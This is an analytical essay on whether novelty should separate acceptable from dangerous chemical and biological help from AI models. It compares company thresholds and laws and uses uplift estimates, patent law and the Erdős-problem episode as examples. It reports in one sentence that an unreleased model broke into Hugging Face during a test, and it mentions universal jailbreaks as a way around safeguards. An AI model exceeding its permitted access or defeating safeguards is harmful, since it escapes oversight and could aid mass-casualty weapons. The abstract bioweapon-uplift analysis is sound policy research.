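# Is novelty the right line between acceptable and dangerous model knowledge?

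## The question and the terms it uses

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules on how much a model must be able to help someone make chemical or biological weapons before the company has to protect the model more strongly. Several companies use two levels. The lower level covers known hazards, meaning weapons or agents that already exist or have been described publicly. The higher level covers new hazards, which policy documents call "novel", meaning weapons or agents with no close precedent. A Chinese technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), similarly separates easier access to known biological agents from faster development of novel ones. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

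Novelty is an intuitive place to draw the line between acceptable and dangerous model knowledge. A library lends a chemistry textbook to anyone with a card, and few people would say that the librarian has armed the borrower. A model that repeats a page of the same textbook seems to add no more than the library did, while a model that works out a weapon nobody had thought of seems to add a new danger. Whether this intuition is right depends on what counts as help, what that help is compared with, and who receives it.

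### Models, dual-use knowledge and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. The term has no agreed definition. The US government has used a related term, "dual-use foundation model", which *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) quotes from a 2023 executive order. That term covers broadly capable models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

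Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also cause harm, and dual-use knowledge is the same idea applied to facts and skills. For example, knowing how a disease spreads helps people stop it but could also help someone start an outbreak. Pannu and colleagues stress that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society, and that only limited areas threaten large-scale harm. A related term, information hazard, means a risk that arises from spreading true information, whether or not that information is new.

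A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, automated filters, checks on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. The developer tests a model, judges whether it has reached the threshold, and if so applies the required safeguards. For example, in July 2025 OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, the lower of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. This activated the safeguards for that level.

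By their developers' own assessments, leading models now fall between the two levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the underlying model at CB-1, the company's threshold for help with non-novel weapons, and below CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. The company says it holds that judgement "with some uncertainty". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model as High for biological and chemical capabilities, below the upper level, Critical. For both companies, the threshold these models have not yet reached in this field is the one that mentions novelty.

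### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much more likely or able a person is to succeed with a model than without it. The baseline is the set of tools and information that the person is assumed to have anyway. In its simplest form uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline alone)

Suppose 5 in 100 people with basic technical training can complete a laboratory task using textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 can complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is the difference, ten percentage points, whether or not the model told anyone something new.

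Both terms in the subtraction depend on choices that are easy to miss, including the choice of people. From here on, a novice is someone with basic technical training, and an expert actor is a person or team with advanced professional training. Usage varies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example of a basic technical background, while the novices in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* have less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology and only home facilities. The difference matters because a model does not help everyone equally. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Specialists working in their own field are more likely to gain speed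 and help with troubleshooting than basic competence, which they already have.

The other choice is what to include in the baseline. Pannu and colleagues compare models with existing technology such as internet search engines, and they cite two small studies in which models from 2023 gave people playing attackers no statistically significant advantage over search. Those models are now several generations old, so the result mainly illustrates the method. Some developers fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI defines its High level relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic describes its novel-weapons threshold relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

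A fixed date guards against a problem that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls a "shifting goalpost". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If every new model is compared with current tools, which include last year's models, each release can look like a small step. Three points of uplift a year would never look alarming against that moving baseline, even though the total after five years would be fifteen. But as time passes, a comparison with 2021 becomes less useful for judging what withholding a particular model would achieve. The Forum does not settle which baseline is right, and it concedes that developers have no common measure of how much uplift is "significant".

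The library intuition is a claim about the baseline, which should describe what a person would have found, understood and used without the model. If a textbook belongs to that baseline, repeating it seems to produce no uplift, but the textbook's existence does not show that it belongs there.

### An answer, an ability or a release

A rule about novelty could govern a single answer, a model's overall ability, or the release of a model. These are easy to confuse, and a good rule for one may be a poor rule for another.

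Rules on single answers apply while someone is using the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Two months later it cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). On that description, the filter sorts queries by subject, so it could stop a textbook question in a barred field and let through an original idea in a permitted one.

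A capability threshold measures a model's overall ability, meaning what it could help someone do if nothing held it back, rather than what it says in any one conversation. Most published thresholds are of this type. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by the evaluation group METR that found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. A developer could instead limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a crude guide to danger, or the estimated risk itself, which is what everyone cares about but is very hard to estimate. The Forum presents ability as the compromise between them.

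Release is the decision about who gets the model and on what terms. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The two have the same ability but different exposure. Anterola and colleagues represent exposure as a multiplier on expected harm, set at 1 for ordinary public access through a company's servers and below 1 for restricted access. Publishing the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, can push the multiplier above 1, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its protections. In their analysis of cyberattacks, the same model could be unacceptable as a public release but potentially acceptable behind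 strong access controls.

In practice, a model's abilities affect decisions about its release. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes thresholds for identifying a dangerous ability from thresholds for deciding whether a model with that ability can be released safely with safeguards. A developer that finds its model can help design new weapons therefore still has to decide whether to release it.

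Novelty also means something different for an answer, a model's ability, and a conversation. An answer can be old or new in a fairly plain sense. A model's ability can't be classed as either, because most of the output of a model that could help design a new hazard will still be facts that everyone in the field knows. A long conversation can provide real practical help even if every sentence in it has already been published.

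### Four test cases

Four cases, kept abstract, cover most of the ground in dispute.

- **(a) Repeating a published fact.** Someone asks a question, and the model gives an answer that already exists in substantially the same form. This is retrieval.
- **(b) Joining scattered findings.** Several publications each report part of a picture. The model draws a conclusion that follows from them together and that no single source states. This is recombination.
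- **(c) Coaching a novice through known laboratory work.** The result and the written method both exist. What the person lacks is tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgement that written instructions do not fully convey, and the model helps to make up for it.
- **(d) Helping experts design something without precedent.** A trained team has the skills and the facilities, and the model contributes to a new hazard.

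A line based on novelty puts (d) on the dangerous side and (a) on the acceptable side. It also puts (c) on the acceptable side, since the hazard and the method are both old. It does not clearly place (b), where every ingredient is public but the conclusion is not.

Ranking the cases by uplift may give a different order. Coaching could help a person succeed who would otherwise have failed, while a team of specialists might have reached its design without the model, only later. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, identifies three barriers that keep lone attackers from starting epidemics. One of them, the practical skill to make a virus in a laboratory, corresponds closely to case (c). Another is knowing which viruses could cause an epidemic. Righetti says AI could lower this barrier either by discovering new information or by spreading sensitive information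 that already exists, and treats both as a single capability. The two can be equally useful to an attacker.

(c) and (d) also differ in two ways, since the hazard goes from known to new and the person goes from novice to expert. Company thresholds tend to combine the same two changes. When Anterola and colleagues matched the thresholds to scenarios, the lower level corresponded to novices using known agents and the upper level to expert teams working with enhanced or novel ones. If the upper level does mark a greater danger, we cannot tell from the pairing alone whether novelty or expertise is responsible. Adding the case of an expert working on a known hazard would help to separate them.

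### The two claims

In its strongest form, the novelty line rests on two claims. The first is that novelty alone justifies special concern, so a model's ability to help create a new hazard should be treated more strictly than an equal ability to help with a known one. The second is that a model needs no special restriction if everything it supplies is already known. The claims are logically independent. For example, someone could believe that new weapons always deserve extra caution and still think that coaching novices towards old ones is intolerable.

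Major developers do not act on the second claim. Anthropic commits to filters, access controls and security measures at its non-novel threshold, and OpenAI's High level also concerns known threats. The claim still appears in the everyday argument that a model cannot do harm by repeating what is already on the internet, and in any baseline that treats all public information as effectively available to everyone.

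Testing either claim requires some account of danger that does not already assume the answer. Anterola and colleagues use a standard one, in which the expected harm from a given type of attack is a product of three quantities:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done when one does. Novelty matters only through its effect on these three, and it can raise one while lowering another. A new agent might raise h if doctors have no treatment for it, but lower P because nobody has shown that it works. Coaching a novice does not change h but can raise both N and P. The formula alone cannot determine which effect is larger, and for biology Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

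Righetti nonetheless gives rough estimates for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI help in question. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, and nobody added further protections, the figure would rise to about 14,000. Adding help with identifying dangerous viruses would raise it to about 50,000. The uncertainty is enormous (his range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000), and the last increase can't be attributed entirely to novelty, because it includes the effect of spreading existing sensitive information. But the sevenfold rise from coaching alone requires no new hazard, which is a problem for the second claim. The estimates fit the first claim better, although they don't isolate the effect of novelty well enough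 to confirm it.

A defender of the novelty line could argue more modestly that novelty might be a useful warning sign, even if neither claim holds without exception. Thresholds are practical tools, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk". The defender would need to show that novelty identifies dangerous cases better than other things a developer could look at, such as the size of the uplift, the severity of the possible harm, or the number of people a model would newly enable to cause it.

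## Where current AI rules mention known and novel weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both set one level for novices and a higher one for experts, and both use the word "novel" at the higher level. They apply it to different things, and under OpenAI's rules a model can reach the higher level with a weapon that governments already regulate. Google DeepMind, Meta and the main AI laws mostly don't use the word. California's law comes closest to making novelty decisive because it excludes public information, though it doesn't single out new weapons.

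### Anthropic's definitions

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives its lower threshold the heading "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them, provided the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Only the heading limits the threshold to non-novel weapons, since neither "known" nor "existing" appears in the definition. Taken literally, the definition would also cover a model that helped a science graduate make a novel weapon.

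Anthropic originally called the upper threshold "Novel chemical/biological weapons production", in version 3.0 from February 2026, but the definition did not contain the word "novel". It covered models able to significantly help threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", make and use weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The definition therefore included existing weapons capable of that much damage and excluded new ones that could kill only a few thousand people.

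Version 3.3 changed the definition on 26 May 2026. To meet it, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic sees as the main barrier to novel development of these weapons. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to take an agent from design through to deployment without having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. The weapon's consequences must be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest, made five other changes but did not change either weapons threshold.

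So one condition became harder for a model to meet and the other became easier. Significant help is no longer enough, since the model has to replace the specialist. But the harm no longer has to go far beyond COVID-19, since matching it is sufficient. Two imaginary models show the effect:

- The first gives a skilled team a large advantage in developing a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a specialist to finish the work. This model crosses the February threshold and not the current one.
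- The second replaces the specialist completely, but only for weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19 did. This model crosses the current threshold and not the February one.

Whether the revision made the policy more cautious overall depends on which kind of model arrives first. Partial help usually comes before full replacement, which suggests that the new wording will tend to take effect later. That expectation would be wrong if weapons far worse than COVID-19 are so difficult to make that hardly any model could give significant help with them. In that case, models might have become able to assist with a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 without reaching the February threshold.

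In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) gives one reason for the revision, "to better track the threat model of concern", and does not identify a case that the old wording got wrong. One plausible problem is that "significantly help" is a weak test for experts. Almost any good research assistant saves an expert team time, and a developer could argue at length about when the saving becomes significant. Whether a model can replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to hire is a clearer test. However, a model could do most of the specialist's work and still fall short of the threshold because of one gap, even if the team could fill that gap another way.

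The new wording also changes what "novel" means in the policy, because the development work has to be novel but the model's contribution does not. If a few hundred specialists could already do what the model does, the model may contain no knowledge that they lack, but it crosses the threshold because it makes their scarce expertise widely available. The central test is whether a team can do the work without a rare specialist, although most people would point to this threshold as the one about new knowledge.

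This test also depends on Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline. Without that baseline, once a freely available model could replace a specialist, the test would be useless for every later model, because no team would "otherwise" need to recruit a specialist.

### What follows when a model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold

Anthropic's requirements for its own models change less at the upper threshold than one might expect. It commits to protections at least as strong as those it already applies at the lower threshold, extended to a wider set of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and to share with policymakers ideas for early detection and response.

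Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. At the upper threshold, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards reliably or to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. It does not promise to meet these recommendations if its competitors do not.

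The extra security makes sense given who the attackers are. In a note on a May 2025 revision, Anthropic explained that the danger at its lower threshold came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, than through theft. With new weapons, one capable team may be enough, and it may also be able to steal a model. The attackers' skill and resources are therefore a reason to treat the two levels differently, but that reason would apply equally to a capable team pursuing an old weapon.

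### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes novelty in its general definitions of High and Critical capabilities, which apply to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement as well as to weapons. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability could well open a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to severe harm that has no close precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

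For biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Unlike Anthropic's policy, this definition includes the word "known". "Counterfactual" means the help must make a difference even to a novice with unlimited access to the tools in OpenAI's 2021 baseline. A model could still reach High by explaining published material that the novice would otherwise have failed to find or follow.

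The definition does not give a number. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among 100,000 people with the right background, that would be either ten potential attackers or 100,000. The distinction between known and new weapons looks like a fairly small source of uncertainty by comparison.

A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is a novel agent comparable to the easily spread, high-mortality agents in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention.

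A "regulated" agent is one that authorities have already identified and placed under control, so it is a known hazard. Yet OpenAI would treat a model that could produce such an agent with nobody involved the same way as a model that helped experts invent a weapon. This looks inconsistent with the general definition of Critical as something without precedent. The two are consistent only if "new threat vector" refers to the whole situation, including who or what does the work, and not just to the agent. On that reading, a model making a long-known agent unaided would be unprecedented.

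Both companies' thresholds largely omit experts who get help with a known weapon, the one case that would separate the effect of novelty from that of expertise. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High level are about novices. Anthropic's upper threshold refers to novel development, and OpenAI's Critical level covers known agents only when no human is needed. A model that let a trained team make an existing weapon in half the time would not, for that reason alone, clearly meet any of these definitions. However, a model that good would probably help novices too, and the safeguards that the lower levels require would then apply to the team as well.

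OpenAI attaches heavier consequences to its upper level than Anthropic does. A High model needs strong safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For biology, the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so where the line falls could decide whether work on a model continues.

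### What OpenAI means by "net new"

The framework contains another idea of newness, which OpenAI uses to choose the dangers it tracks. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular tests, if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and resources, such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI.

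OpenAI says that "as described" includes the scale of the outcome, the person responsible and the cost. If a government laboratory could make a certain weapon in 2021 but a lone science graduate could not, a lone graduate making it now would be net new. So would making a weapon for a few thousand dollars when it once cost ten million. The criterion can therefore cover known weapons as well as new ones.

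"Net new" is a more useful concept than ordinary novelty because it focuses on what has become possible for somebody. It is also much broader, because nearly any substantial uplift is net new if described specifically enough. The criterion therefore does little to separate the High level from the Critical one. It mainly screens out dangers that existed in full before frontier AI and that AI does not increase.

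OpenAI also argues for extra caution about unprecedented risks. Experience with earlier releases is a good guide to existing dangers but of little use for harms that have never occurred, so a developer may need significant safeguards before any damage has been recorded. This reasoning supports caution wherever evidence is missing, so it applies as much to the first time that millions of novices have a capable laboratory tutor as to a new weapon.

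### How OpenAI classifies its latest models

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Two cybersecurity developments prompted the rewrite. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Neither is much of a guide to how the weapons thresholds might change.

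OpenAI seems to have kept using the 2025 thresholds in the meantime. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, restates them with slightly different wording and rates the model High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and Critical for cybersecurity. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate sections for High and Critical biological tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that rate both GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, High in biology and chemistry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't".

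SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is broadly consistent with the official rating. The biosecurity organisation found mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct jump in biological ability.

OpenAI's definition of the biological Critical level gives equal weight to two routes, but the published evidence mostly concerns the one that involves novelty. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed four current tests for this level and filed all four under "novel design". None measures whether a model with access to laboratory equipment could produce a regulated agent unaided. If automated laboratories improve faster than design skills, these tests could miss a model that reaches Critical by producing a known agent.

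OpenAI's High level also covers a very wide range of capability. OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT agent sixteen months and several generations before GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating. The model behind Claude Fable 5.1 likewise sits between Anthropic's two thresholds. Models can become much better at helping people with known weapons and still be officially classified in the lower band.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

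Google DeepMind does not use novelty to define its threshold. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. A scenario could involve a new weapon, but the threshold doesn't require one. This approach is close to the expected-harm formula of Anterola and colleagues, but it specifies the attacker's resources. However, outsiders can't tell how demanding the threshold is without knowing the scenarios.

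Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 also used severity and skill to separate known weapons of medium impact used by less skilled people from high-impact biological weapons used by more skilled people. It rated a model "high" risk if the model gave significant uplift towards one of the listed scenarios, and "critical" if it would uniquely enable somebody to carry one out. OpenAI's labels are similar, but under Meta's scheme a model could be critical because it enabled a novice to carry out a scenario involving a known weapon. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, so the two companies started from similar ideas about risk but set their highest thresholds differently.

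### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so is by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition doesn't distinguish between known and new weapons or between novices and experts, so it covers an expert who gets help with an existing weapon, a case the two companies' thresholds largely leave out.

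The law then excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, roughly a large general-purpose AI model. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to the claim that a model needs no special restriction when everything it supplies is already known. The exclusion depends on whether the information is public, not on whether the weapon is new, so it covers a published account of a new weapon but not an unpublished improvement to an old one.

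The exclusion counts only sources other than foundation models, so a developer cannot cite a rival's chatbot as proof that something is public. But it has no fixed date, so its scope grows with the published record, and a finding can fall within it as soon as a journal publishes it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, use fixed dates, so a paper published in 2026 does not become part of OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools.

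A more serious difficulty is that publicly accessible information can still be out of a particular person's reach. A fact in an obscure thesis is as public as one in an encyclopaedia. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took some account of people's practical ability to find information, because it excluded only what an ordinary person could reasonably access from other sources. SB 53's exclusion depends only on whether the information is publicly accessible in a similar form, so it treats the whole public record as part of everyone's baseline.

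It is less clear whether the exclusion covers coaching. If a model guides a novice through months of known laboratory work, a developer could argue that every sentence was public. A regulator could reply that diagnosing the novice's particular mistakes is expert-level assistance, and that no public source contained it in a substantially similar form. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because advice fitted to one person's failed experiment does not usually exist anywhere else. However, the exclusion refers to "information" and the main definition refers to "assistance", and the text does not explain how the two relate.

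The exclusion narrows the risks that a developer's legally required framework has to cover. It does not authorize a model to give any particular answer, and companies can cover more risks than the law requires. Anthropic states in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense and addresses definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. The policy's non-novel threshold has no exception for public information.

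New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's SB 53, and the amended law appears to share SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for public information. If so, the two states treat retrieval the same way, and a developer that has already worked out what counts as "substantially similar" for California will have little reason to repeat that analysis for New York.

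The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models must assess the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. This risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Helping novices with an old weapon would count as lowering barriers, while helping with a more destructive new weapon, or helping experts make a known one more harmful, would count as increasing impact. The Code covers most of what the companies use the word "novel" for, without requiring developers to decide whether a weapon is new.

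| Rule | Actor | Type of hazard | Degree of help | Baseline | Does novelty decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Significant help | None stated in the definition | No, it appears only in the heading |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Novel development, harm at least comparable to COVID-19 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | Partly, since the model must also replace scarce expertise |
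| OpenAI, High | Novices | Known biological or chemical threats | Meaningful help that enables creation | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Yes, the definition is limited to known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, help for experts | Experts | Highly dangerous novel threat | Enables development | None stated in the definition | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical, full automation | No human needed | Regulated or novel biological threat | Completes the full cycle | None stated in the definition | No |
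| Google DeepMind, 2025 text | People with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | Uplift that adds severe expected harm | None stated in the threshold | No |
| Meta, 2025 text | Low to high skill, depending on the weapon | Known medium-impact or high-impact weapons | Significant uplift, or uniquely enabling | Existing tools and resources | No |
| California SB 53 | Anyone | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Expert-level assistance | Public sources other than foundation models, with no fixed date | Not for the weapon, but public information is excluded |
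| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors, and accidents | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact | No fixed date | No |

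## What counts as new, and new to whom

OpenAI's Critical level applies the word "novel" to a threat, Anthropic's upper threshold applies it to development work, and California's exclusion depends on whether information is already public. These are different kinds of newness, and a model's output can have one without the others. At least four matter here:

- An output is new to the user if the person reading it did not know it before.
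- It is new to the public record if nobody has published it in substantially the same form.
- It describes a new object if the thing itself has no close precedent. A new hazard is new in this sense.
- It describes a new method if it gives a different way of reaching something that already exists.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a distinction that helps with the first two. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, "so far as we know", nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's comparison is psychologically creative even though Shakespeare made it first. Boden would give her less credit if an adult had been steering the conversation and already mentioned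 one or more of the key ideas.

Her distinction needs adjusting for AI because an idea could be new to the model or to its user. A model that recites a memorised sentence has created nothing, but the sentence may be completely new to the person reading it. We can test a model's inventiveness by what is new to the model, but uplift depends on what the user didn't already know.

### The four test cases again

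| Test case | New to the user? | New to the public record? | New object? | New method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Repeating a published fact | Often | No | No | No |
| (b) Joining scattered findings | Usually | Yes, though the ingredients are public | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| (c) Coaching a novice | Yes | Only the advice fitted to that person | No | No |
| (d) Designing something without precedent | Yes, even to experts | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

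Only the first column has something close to a "yes" in every row, and company rules and laws mention it least. Case (d) is the only one that always involves a new object, but a specialist team could make such an object with textbook techniques alone.

None of the four cases is mainly about a new method. A rule limited to new weapons would not cover a cheaper or simpler way to make an old one, even though such a method could increase both the number of people who try to make the weapon and their chance of success.

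A harmless example from mathematics shows how a method can be new when the result is not. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on a recent paper about gradient descent, a standard way of finding a function's minimum by repeatedly stepping downhill. The first version of that gradient descent paper proved that no step makes more progress than the one before it if the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro that version and asked for a better limit. The model proved the result for step sizes up to 1.5/L in under 18 minutes.

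A second version of the paper, already online, had reached the best possible value, 1.75/L. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web. The model's answer was therefore new to it but weaker than the one in the second version, and its proof was different.

### How patent law grades newness

Patent examiners routinely judge how new inventions are, and US law gives them two separate tests. The first is novelty. USPTO's *2131 Anticipation* (2017), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, says an invention fails this test only if a single earlier source contains every element of it, expressly or inherently. If the elements are spread over two documents, the invention still counts as novel.

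The earlier source must also be detailed enough for a person of ordinary skill to make the thing "without undue experimentation", according to *§7.04 Enablement Standard for Anticipatory Prior Art*, a chapter from a reference work on patents. A paper that names a compound without enabling anyone to make it does not count against a later inventor. California's exclusion for public information has no comparable condition.

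The second test is non-obviousness. An invention that passes the first test still fails if, at the time, it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). Teleflex controlled a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor attached to a pivot that stays in place. An earlier patent, Asano, described an adjustable pedal with such a pivot. Manufacturers already sold sensors that could be fitted to ordinary pedals, and another patent, Smith, advised mounting the sensor on a part that does not move, so that the wires would not chafe. The Court unanimously held that mounting a sensor on the fixed pivot of Asano's pedal was obvious.

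The appeals court had decided the other way because it required a specific teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the earlier designs. The Supreme Court thought this too rigid. It reasoned that a skilled person can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle, and is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". Evidence against obviousness can include earlier work that warned against the combination, a long-standing need, or failed attempts by others.

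Together, the two tests give three grades of newness. In the lowest grade, one source already contains all the information, so providing it is retrieval. In the middle grade, the parts are spread across several sources, and a skilled person would have combined them. In the highest grade, the parts may all be public, but a skilled person would not have combined them. Both of the upper grades can be recombination, so dividing information only into old and new hides a large difference between them.

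Patent law's grades of inventiveness do not measure danger. They help decide who deserves a monopoly, and a highly inventive device may be harmless, such as a better corkscrew. Whether an invention counts as obvious also depends on whose skill the court has in mind. In KSR it was someone with a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, who was familiar with pedal controls. A combination that is obvious to that person might never occur to a novice, so a model that supplied an "obvious" conclusion could still give the novice a great deal of uplift.

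Patent rulings are also slow and sometimes wrong. The patent office granted the Teleflex patent in May 2001, and the Supreme Court found the disputed claim obvious in April 2007, after two lower courts had disagreed with each other. The Court's reasoning assumed a hypothetical designer who knew about the Asano patent, which the patent examiner had never been shown.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

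Mathematics is useful for testing the line between retrieval and creation because the claims are precise, others can check them, and a true answer hurts nobody. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed problems in more than a thousand papers and many letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public online list of them and marks each as open or solved.

On 12 October 2025, Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search", having found that one listed problem had been solved 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open", and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, amplified the news. The Decoder quotes a post, which Weil later deleted, saying that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously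 unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, recounts that objections came within hours and that Bubeck began to backtrack the next day. The evidence could hardly have been better, since anyone could read the old proofs. The solutions were new to Bloom, who knew the list better than anyone, but they were already in the literature. In their paper the following month, Bubeck and his co-authors put this work in a chapter on literature search and new results in a separate chapter.

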